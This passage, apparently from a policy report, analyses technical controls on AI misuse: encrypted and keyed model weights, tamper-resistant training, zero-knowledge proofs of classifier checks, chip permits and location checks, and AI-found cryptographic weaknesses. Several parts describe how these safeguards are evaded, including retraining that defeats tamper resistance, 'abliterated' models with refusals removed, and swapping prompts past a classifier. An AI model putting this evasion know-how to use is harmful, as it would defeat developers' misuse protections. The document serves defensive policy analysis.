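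SecureDNA hides an order from the screening service, but not from the company that makes the DNA. Its designers reported in 2024 that they had tried the system on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders from the United States, Europe and China. Someone still has to check the customer, because a vaccine laboratory and an attacker might order the same piece.

Prompts are much harder to match in this way. A dangerous virus has a known sequence, and specialists can predict many of the variants that would still work and add them to the list. A dangerous question can be worded in many ways, and translating it or changing one word produces a completely different number, so it no longer matches. Software can compare meanings instead of exact words, but doing so under encryption takes far more computation and again produces a score with false alarms. There is also no list of forbidden meanings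 to compare with, because a doctor and a poisoner may ask the same question.

### Proving that a check took place

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof can show that a particular answer came from a particular AI model without disclosing the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that hides them and that it can't later change. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows weights that fit both the fingerprint and the equations.

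The checker can verify the result without redoing the calculation. Many of these systems turn the equations into polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the checker tests one point chosen at random from 2^256 possibilities, a false polynomial of degree one million passes with a probability of at most 1,000,000 / 2^256, which is practically zero.

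The same method could help detect misuse. A customer who hosts a model could prove that the approved classifier had scored every prompt as harmless, without revealing the prompts. The proof would also have to show that the model answered those same prompts. Otherwise the customer could run the classifier on harmless prompts and give the model different ones.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need up to 19 hours. Classifiers can be much smaller than the models they guard, so proofs about classifiers should become practical sooner. For now, attestation gives a similar assurance with far less delay, provided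 that one trusts the chip maker. Neither method makes the classifier more accurate, so each of the five harmful conversations it missed in the biology example would still come with a valid proof.

### What the quarrel over private messages adds

The debate about scanning encrypted messages and photos began before the one about prompts. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage, and that staff would look only after about 30 matches. Critics objected immediately, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to search for such material, even in encrypted messages. After long resistance, the EU's governments left compulsory scanning out of the negotiating position they agreed on in November 2025.

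*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Bellovin and thirteen other security researchers, argues against scanning messages on users' phones. Encryption is supposed to guarantee that only the sender and the recipient can read a message, and a scanner breaks that guarantee by reading the message before it is encrypted. Users can't see the list of material the scanner looks for. Software that looks for illegal pictures can look for political leaflets just as easily if a government demands it. The scanner also gives attackers a new target, and determined criminals can avoid it, so the honest majority loses the most privacy.

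Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials in British intelligence, replied in 2022 that these dangers depend on the design. They thought engineers could build safe ways to scan for child abuse if, for example, independent child-protection groups controlled the list and people reviewed the matches. They also argued that providers who see nothing leave victims without help.

The case for scanning is in one way stronger for chatbots than for messaging apps, because a messaging company only carries messages between people, while an AI provider's own system processes the prompt and writes the reply. It is reasonable to expect a company to check what its product is helping someone do, just as a chemical supplier may ask about an odd order. But people also tell chatbots things they would tell a doctor or a close friend, and many do not realise that a stranger may read them.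 There is also more reason to worry that the list of scanning targets will grow, because a language classifier can be retrained to look for any subject, while Apple's system could only find copies of known pictures.

The case for checking prompts is strongest when the classifier looks for only a few severe kinds of misuse, outsiders can audit those categories, and no person reads a conversation until the classifier has raised more than one flag. Even then, a provider can check only prompts sent to its own service. Anyone who objects to the classifier, for good reasons or bad ones, can download an open-weight model and run it without one.

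## Control over models that run outside the developer's servers

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't control how they use it. Many organisations want a less extreme arrangement. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company may want to run a closed model on its own machines. The developer then usually can't keep logs or see the prompts, and has to rely on controls shipped with the model or built into the chips.

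### An encrypted file and its key

The developer can start by encrypting the weights before delivering them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, describe a file format for this. A model file contains many tensors, which are tables of weights, and a header that lists their names, shapes and positions. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable, so that software can still find its way around the file, and encrypts the tables:

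1. The developer's software encrypts each table with a separate random key.
2. It encrypts all these small keys with one master key, *k*, and puts them in the header together with rules about who may receive *k*.
3. It signs the header, so that a customer cannot quietly change "only this hospital's machines" to "any machine". The developer can now send the file over any network, or even post it publicly.
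4. The customer's software checks the signature and sends the header to a key broker, a server that holds *k*, along with evidence about the machine, such as an attestation.
5. If the evidence fits the rules, the broker sends *k*. The software decrypts each table when it first needs it and keeps the readable version in memory.

Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In one widely used program for running models, the largest model took 112 seconds to load instead of about 8, but then produced text almost as fast as the unencrypted version. Little of the loading time went to decryption, which took 13.5% of it for a table of about 300 megabytes. Moving data around in memory took most of the rest.

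The format protects the model against an attacker who has the file but not the keys, provided the broker is trustworthy. Once the broker releases the key *k*, the decrypted weights sit in the memory of a machine that the customer controls, and a skilled administrator can save them to an unencrypted file. The broker can refuse to send *k* again, which ends access for an honest customer whose contract has expired but not for someone who has already saved the decrypted weights.

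Some of the rules are also checked on the customer's computer, where the customer can alter the software that checks them. The broker's rules are harder to evade if a chip authenticates the evidence. Confidential computing can then prevent the administrator from accessing the decrypted weights. But the customer owns both the building and the machine, so they can spend months trying to open the hardware without anyone noticing.

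These measures keep outsiders from using the model, but an approved customer who wants to cause harm still gets the whole model, with more privacy than the developer's own service would offer.

### A model with a piece missing

A developer can also control who uses a model by distributing most of its weights in readable form and holding back a small part without which the rest is useless. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called AdaLoc. In each layer, AdaLoc ranks the neurons (the small units that combine numbers and pass on the result) by the total size of their weights. It records the weights of the top 5% and replaces them with zeros. The recorded values are the key, which an authorised user writes back to restore the model.

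The damage grows with depth because each layer works on the corrupted output of the one before. For a simple network with *L* layers, Wang and colleagues calculate that the lock cuts the upper limit on how much the outputs can vary to at most 0.95^*L* of its former value, which is 54% after 12 layers and 0.04% after 152. In practice the lock worked better than this limit suggests. On a task with four possible answers, where guessing scores 25%, the score of BERT, a text model whose basic version has 12 layers, fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

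Earlier keyed models lost their protection when the owner retrained them for a new task. After such retraining, three of them let users without the key score between 76% and 87% on a test with 100 categories of picture. AdaLoc's owner changes only the missing 5%, so each update needs a new key and the distributed part stays useless. These are the results for ResNet-152, a program that classifies images:

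| Test | Guessing | With the key | Without the key | After an attacker retrained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 10% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 10% | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1% | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The attacker in the last column had up to 20% of the relevant training data and recovered a little of the model's ability. Someone with more data might recover more, and the tests did not cover attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the neurons. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a locked network, but an attacker does not need the original weights, only some that work.

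It is also unclear whether the method would work on a much larger model. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters and BERT's basic version about 110 million, and both were tested only on sorting things into categories. Wang and colleagues tested no model that writes text, and they warn that the key might be less stable in one because its abilities may be spread more widely. For a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight, a 5% key would take up 50 gigabytes, whereas the protected area of a phone chip typically offers programs about 10 megabytes. Once an authorised user restores the missing weights, they have a complete model that anyone can copy.

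### Making harmful retraining fail

Encrypted files and keyed models limit use to people who have a key. Some researchers want a model that anyone can use but nobody can retrain for harm. This approach targets harmful use directly, and it would matter most for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain them.

One method is to rehearse the attack during training. The developer copies the current weights θ, retrains the copy on harmful material as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful skill it has gained. The developer then adjusts θ to reduce

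*R*(θ) + λ × *H*(*A*(θ)),

where *A*(θ) is the model after the rehearsed attack, *H* is its harmful skill, *R* is the original model's error on ordinary tasks, and λ sets how much the developer cares about resistance. A high λ may make the model worse at ordinary work.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that an 8-billion-parameter model trained against simulated attacks kept its safeguards through hundreds of steps of retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined the method and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it, so a model trained this way may still be open to attacks its developer didn't simulate.

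The developer can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing texts relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. But they could still use the missing information when a user supplied it in the prompt, so this method works better against someone who lacks the knowledge than against someone who needs help applying it.

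In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave models that resist retraining their lowest readiness rating. Results from models trained on filtered data are more encouraging, but those models were less than 1% the size of a trillion-parameter model.

### A chip that needs a permit

Controls in the chip do not depend on what an attacker has done to the weights. A developer can tie a model to certain chips by encrypting its master key so that only those chips can recover it. Because this is still encryption, it fails if someone extracts the unencrypted weights. A model whose calculations only work on special hardware would be harder to move, but this idea had no prototype as of 2025.

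Other proposals restrict the chip whatever model it runs, so in principle they could affect even a published model. Under an offline licence, a chip would need a fresh signed permit to keep running at full power:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a number *i*, a counter *n* that can only go up, and the licensing body's public key.
2. The licensing body uses its private key *s* to sign a permit, σ = Sign(*s*, (*i*, *n* + 1, *q*)), where *q* is the amount of work allowed.
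3. The owner delivers the permit by any means, even on a memory stick, so the chip need not be online.
4. The chip checks the signature, its own number and the counter. It then raises the counter and works at full speed until it has used up *q*, after which it slows down or stops.

The chip's number prevents an owner from using one permit for many chips, and the counter prevents anyone from using a permit twice. If each permit covers 90 days of normal work, a chip that smugglers take at a random moment would have about 45 days left on average. Shorter permits reduce that time but make it more likely that a hospital loses service because a permit arrives late.

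Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to check what the chip is computing, which a permit does not reveal. In this design, a small secure processor sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor examines the chip's instructions and data, and lets a computation continue only if it complies with rules that authorised parties can update.

Such a processor could enforce some rules more easily than others. It could count how many chips are working together and stop a forbidden training run. Recognising a forbidden model is harder, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. A list of permitted models would avoid that problem, but it would also block every researcher who had altered a model for good reasons. Judging prompts would require a classifier inside the case, and classifiers produce false alarms. Barnett and colleagues rated controls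 of this type low as well.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Location checks are closer to being used in practice. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that modern AI chips can prove their identity with a digital signature. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay.

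Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be at most about 100 × *t* km away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts it within about 1,000 km. If a server in Singapore got that reply from a chip that should be in neighbouring Malaysia, the chip could not be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore and would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

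The 1,000 km is only an upper limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Radio signals travel faster than signals in cables, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a radio link could keep the chip somewhat farther away than 1,000 km. A cautious checker would therefore assume radio speed and conclude only that the chip was within 1,500 km. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area down.

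The server locates the private key that signed the reply, not the chip itself. If someone could extract the key from a smuggled chip, another machine could use it to answer from Malaysia. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may equally be broken, switched off or behind a bad connection, so someone has to go and check.

### What Congress and Nvidia have settled on

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of chips had secretly reached China in three months. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill against such smuggling, centred on location checks, which it would have required on exported chips within 180 days.

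The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Its text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to issue a final rule. Companies might comply through on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted firm that every chip is accounted for, or signal-delay checks. The text exempts chips inside the United States, and Commerce could waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and national security and if other export powers had not solved the problem.

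Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the measure for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Her unnamed sources said the measure had changed little. Congress still had to pass the bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

Critics fear the mechanisms would give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it. The warning applies to new remote functions in a chip, but less to the June text's option of sending an inspector to count the chips.

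In reply, the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, which is an overstatement. The June text says that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a set area) or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity, but it does not forbid companies to add such features. Under this provision, the bill would create a system for tracking chips, but not the permits that could make a smuggled chip stop working.

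Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, now requires some customers to use chip tracking, which an industry group it belonged to had called untested and possibly infeasible. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects data from the servers on which a customer installs it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes how Nvidia has used such data and network delays to estimate where chips are. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners.

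Nvidia went further on 30 November. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, every "neocloud" (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites, but it has not announced any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not set a deadline and that only its two newest generations of chips support attestation with the software.

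When Nvidia launched the software, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it could not switch off a chip and that smugglers could decline to install it. The new requirement partly answers the second objection, but a shell company could still install the software, pass an inspection and later ship the chips elsewhere. Nvidia might then notice that the chips had stopped reporting, but might not know where they were.

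### Who is renting the chip

A chip can stay in Malaysia while someone in another country uses it over the internet. American rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. Congress may add limits through the AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence package.

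A cloud company has to find out who its customers are to know whether it needs such a licence. It can check company records, owners and payment details, much as OpenAI does for trusted access. A front company in a permitted country may still pass these checks, especially if the real user pays through it.

These rules sort customers by country because their purpose is to keep China from training advanced models. A terrorist in a permitted country would be treated like any other customer. He would also need far fewer chips to run a model than a company needs to train one. Eight Nvidia H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Many cloud companies rent out machines of that size, and smaller models run on a good desktop computer. Checking every such rental would burden a huge number of researchers and businesses, and the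 seller would still know only the size and length of the job, not what the customer asked the model.

### No key to withdraw

A developer that publishes a model has given everyone the readable weights, so it has no key left to withhold. It can delete the file from its website, but the copies on other computers still work. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9% of them obey a request to delete it, ten copies remain, and any of their owners can post the file again.

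The developer can still set licence terms, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that these are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. The developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Obtaining a model without safeguards takes little skill, because other people have already removed them and shared the altered models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Many are probably variants of the same few originals. Honest users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking retraining weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests did not detect it.

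### What a few months buy

Developers cannot recall a published model, so the value of guarding closed models depends on how soon published ones catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. AISI tested two leading Chinese models and estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Suppose a defence takes *D* months to build, published models follow closed ones after *L* months, and the closed model's developer gives defenders access *h* months before everyone else. If defenders start at once, the public is exposed for

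*D* − (*L* + *h*)

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. With a ten-month defence and two months of early access, a lag of four months leaves four months of exposure, and a lag of seven leaves one. A cloud company that can repair a flaw within days has plenty of time. A government that needs several years to make all DNA suppliers screen their orders gains very little from a few months.

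Four months is too short to measure some of the dangers, because a large laboratory trial with novices takes more than a year of work. A developer that publishes a model matching the best closed models of four months earlier will probably do so before anyone has finished such a trial on those closed models.

The lag is also an average over tests, and an attacker may not need the best model. Once a published model can do what the attacker needs, securing newer closed models no longer helps against that attack, though it may delay a worse one.

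### Limiting the spread or preparing for it

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also claimed that openness lets people find and repair vulnerabilities.

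The Hugging Face investigators turned to open-weight models when closed ones refused to help, which is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. The claim about repairs is weaker. Openness helps outsiders find faults in a model, but a repair reaches only those who install the new version, and an attacker would keep the old one.

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their positions can overlap, because someone can oppose a general ban and still want the most dangerous models to stay closed.

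In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should strengthen society's defences instead of trying to limit the spread of AI. They say limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given capability keeps falling. They also argue that limits concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure or break-in can do more damage.

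They also doubt that a model is the right place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a customer who will use it for marketing from one who will use it for fraud. Email filters, browsers and banks can detect more of what happens next. They would therefore put the main protection there and help defenders use AI.

The argument is strong for cloud services and other systems that can be repaired quickly. It is weaker for old industrial equipment, and weaker still for diseases. Better ventilation, faster vaccine development and universal DNA screening would help, but they take years to put in place, and even a quickly developed vaccine comes too late for the people who fall ill before it is ready.

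Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on AI spreading through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt. If a new model suddenly makes a dangerous task much easier, society may need a delay to build the defences they recommend. Delay and preparation are therefore compatible, although governments with limited money and attention may neglect one for the other.

Özcan and colleagues propose to combine them. Developers would publish a model only after a risk assessment suited to its abilities, while governments prepared for misuse. This seems most worthwhile for models with advanced biological skills, because a developer can delay publication but cannot undo it. In 2025, however, they found no common standard for such decisions, and one company could release, with hardly any testing, a model that another considered too dangerous to release. Several leading open-weight developers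 are Chinese, so an American or European rule that they did not follow would do little to lengthen the lag.

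## Whether the cryptography itself will hold

Encrypted weights, sealed machines, passkeys and chip permits all depend on calculations that are easy with the right key and, as far as anyone knows, impractical without it. Nobody has proved that the methods in everyday use are impractical to break. Cryptographers trust a method because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. Researchers at AI companies now use their own models to try to break these methods, and their findings in late 2026 worried the US government.

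### Three parts that can fail separately

Most of the safeguards combine three kinds of cryptography:

| Part | Where AI developers use it | If it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | Weights and logs on a disk | A thief who has copied the encrypted file can read it |
| Public-key exchange | Connections with customers; sending keys to sealed machines | Anyone who recorded the traffic can read the prompts, the answers and any keys in it |
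| Digital signatures | Passkey logins, software updates, attestations, chip permits | A stranger can log in as a member, pass off hostile software as approved, or forge a permit |

A break in any of the cryptographic safeguards would let outsiders in, but it would make no difference to a malicious customer whom the developer has already approved.

Symmetric encryption is the sturdiest of these. Even the best known quantum method would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on the symmetric cipher AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. However, systems often send the symmetric key under public-key encryption, and a thief who can break that gets the key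 without attacking AES.

Public-key methods are more exposed to quantum computers. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography on the difficulty of undoing a step like the g^*a* in the key exchange. A large enough quantum computer could do both, as Patton and Schwabe (2025) explain in *Prepping for post-quantum*. No such machine exists yet, as far as the public knows.

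Post-quantum cryptography consists of methods that should withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has approved ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In outline, the owner of a key picks a secret list of numbers *s* and publishes a table *A* together with

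*b* = *As* + *e*,

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. With them, every known method takes an impractical amount of work once the lists are long enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA build *A* from a repeating pattern, which keeps the keys short. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, and they have long worried that the pattern might also help an attacker. Even so, agreeing on a key with a common version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of messages, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method.

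### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

An invented example shows how a faster method can be useless in practice. Suppose the old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/5) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)^3). When *n* is 1,024, the old attack takes about 2^205 steps and the new one takes 2^1000. The new attack is faster only when *n* is about 13,000 or more.

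The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 researchers, judged that using Anthropic's method against today's encryption would take a "galactic" number of quantum operations, a figure with at least 302 digits. Reviewers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would take a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The first figure counts operations and the second counts quantum bits, but either puts the attack out of reach. The group also wrote that Anthropic had found no faster attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

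Anthropic showed drafts to several members of the group beforehand, but it published the papers and proofs, so other cryptographers can check the result and the group's verdict.

The papers made Anthropic less confident in structured lattices over the long run and more confident in lattices without the repeating pattern. This also matters for homomorphic encryption, whose practical schemes mostly use structured lattices. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, calls for other mathematical foundations for such schemes, at least as a backup.

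### What the NSA was warning about

Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these, alongside quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

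Reuters reporters could not reconcile the two statements, according to iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*. The statements may be compatible, since a weakness that attackers can't exploit for several years is still serious for an owner who needs that long to replace equipment. But nobody can confirm this without knowing what the weakness is.

Some early coverage linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers. A US official denied the link in a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled the question in a joint statement on 5 December. Each company's researchers, working independently with models not yet on sale, had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws have nothing to do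 with the lattice papers, and NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public, a more modest claim than the Financial Times account of software able to break certain encryption standards.

The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Neither they nor the government have named the affected algorithms or said how much an attack would cost. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues available on 4 December. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced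 that they would move away from P-256. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. The Financial Times reported that it was not, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*.

Elliptic curves therefore look like the better guess. The NSA's willingness to accept larger RSA keys as a stopgap also supports that guess, but none of this confirms it.

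Cryptographers can call a scheme "broken" even when attacking it remains impractical. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, and a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need some ten trillion years to finish it. If someone found an attack that took 2^108 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need about ten million years. At 2^80 steps, it would need two weeks. The public does not know where in this range the new weaknesses fall.

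### Replacing the old methods in time

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gives federal agencies until 2035 to complete the change. The most valuable and highest-impact systems have earlier deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems, which handle classified and military information, must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, which is less exact than Matishak and Martin's account. These deadlines may become earlier again, because NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

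Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish the work on their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That target is ambitious, but they may need to meet it. If open-weight models lag as far behind in mathematics as AISI estimates they do in cyber abilities, then, counting from December 2026, anyone could have a model capable of finding similar weaknesses by some point between April and July 2027. The lag may well be longer in this case, since the models that found the weaknesses are not yet on sale. Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on common cryptography, but these will not apply to other developers' models.

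The lattice papers are a poor reason to delay migration. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that companies that stop migrating stay on methods such as RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Still, newer mathematics has had less testing. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break the smallest version of SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had survived years of review, in about an hour.

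The review group therefore recommends hybrids of an old method and a new one. The two sides agree on one key, *k*₁, with elliptic curves and another, *k*₂, with ML-KEM, and use the hash H(*k*₁, *k*₂) to encrypt the conversation. An eavesdropper has to break both methods. If one had a 10% chance of being broken within ten years and the other had an independent 2% chance, the chance of both being broken would be 0.2%. The real chance is probably higher, because an AI system unusually good at this kind of mathematics might find weaknesses in both. The group also wants systems that let their owners replace one method quickly.

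### Keys that nobody can update

Owners can't quickly replace a cryptographic method that a manufacturer has built into a chip. When a server or AI chip starts, it checks the signature on its first piece of software against a public key fixed in its circuits. The manufacturer fixes the key there so that an intruder can't replace it, but this also stops the owner from replacing it.

If someone learned to calculate private keys from public ones, they could sign hostile software that every chip of that type would accept. They could also forge attestations to make a key service release the key to an AI model's weights. Chip permits have the same weakness, since anyone who worked out the licensing body's private key could keep smuggled chips running. An update over the internet might not fix this, because the chip would check the update with the broken method.

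The NSA warned that such algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). An older chip may also lack the memory or circuits for post-quantum algorithms. A signature takes up 4,627 bytes with the strongest version of ML-DSA, compared with 64 bytes with P-256. The NSA advises operators to plan to replace hardware, and to isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix immediately. A company that rents out AI chips over the internet can't isolate them for long. A chip it buys in December 2026 and uses for five years will still be running in December 2031, after the federal deadline for signatures on important systems.

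Passkeys are much easier to replace, because OpenAI can ask each member to register a new device. But if the signature method were broken, passkeys would lose one of their main advantages until members did so, because a thief who stole the list of public keys from the server could calculate the private keys and log in.

### Recorded now, read later

An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. For an ordinary connection, the attacker stores the ciphertext together with g^*a* and g^*b* from the key exchange. If the attacker can one day calculate *a*, they can derive the key and decrypt the traffic within moments. Changing to ML-KEM protects future conversations but not those already recorded.

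Signatures carry less of this risk, because a login forged in 2036 using a 2026 signature method will fail if the server no longer accepts that method. This may be why the executive order sets an earlier date for key exchange than for signatures.

A common rule of thumb compares three periods. If data has to stay secret for *x* years, the change to new encryption takes *y* years, and a practical attack arrives in *z* years, the owner has a problem when

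*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about an inherited disease and wants the conversation kept private for 40 years. The provider changes its encryption in six months, and a practical attack on the old encryption arrives in ten years. A question sent on the last day before the change becomes readable nine and a half years later, about 30 years too early. Many prompts need long-term privacy, including medical questions, requests for legal advice and business plans. A security researcher's prompts about an unrepaired flaw, though, become less sensitive once everyone has installed the repair.

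A thief who has copied a model's encrypted weights but not the key might also have recorded the message in which a key service sent that key to a machine. Breaking the public-key encryption on this message would unlock the whole model. If that took until 2036, newer models would long since have overtaken the stolen one and left it with little commercial value, but its dangerous abilities would remain. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen in 2026 could still do so, although many of the software flaws it could describe would be gone.

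How much harm the old file could add depends on what else was available by then. If published models had reached the same biological skill in 2027, a thief would gain almost nothing by decrypting it. But if governments had kept that skill out of published models, the file would be one of the few ways around the restriction. Encrypted weights therefore need long-lasting protection most if the other controls have worked.

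### The likelier ways to fail

Encryption can fail even when its mathematics is sound. Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014, let attackers read the memory of web servers that used OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library. That memory could contain passwords and private keys. Server owners had to fix the software and also replace any keys that might have leaked.

Attackers often simply steal keys and passwords, as in the campaign that took more than 50,000 secrets. Insiders may not need to steal credentials. An engineer with permission to decrypt the weights can copy them, and the people who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment used access that already existed.

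Weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography have caused damage too, usually after system owners ignored warnings. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, used a forged signature to pass as a Microsoft update. The forgery exploited MD5, a hash function that researchers had shown to be unsafe years earlier.

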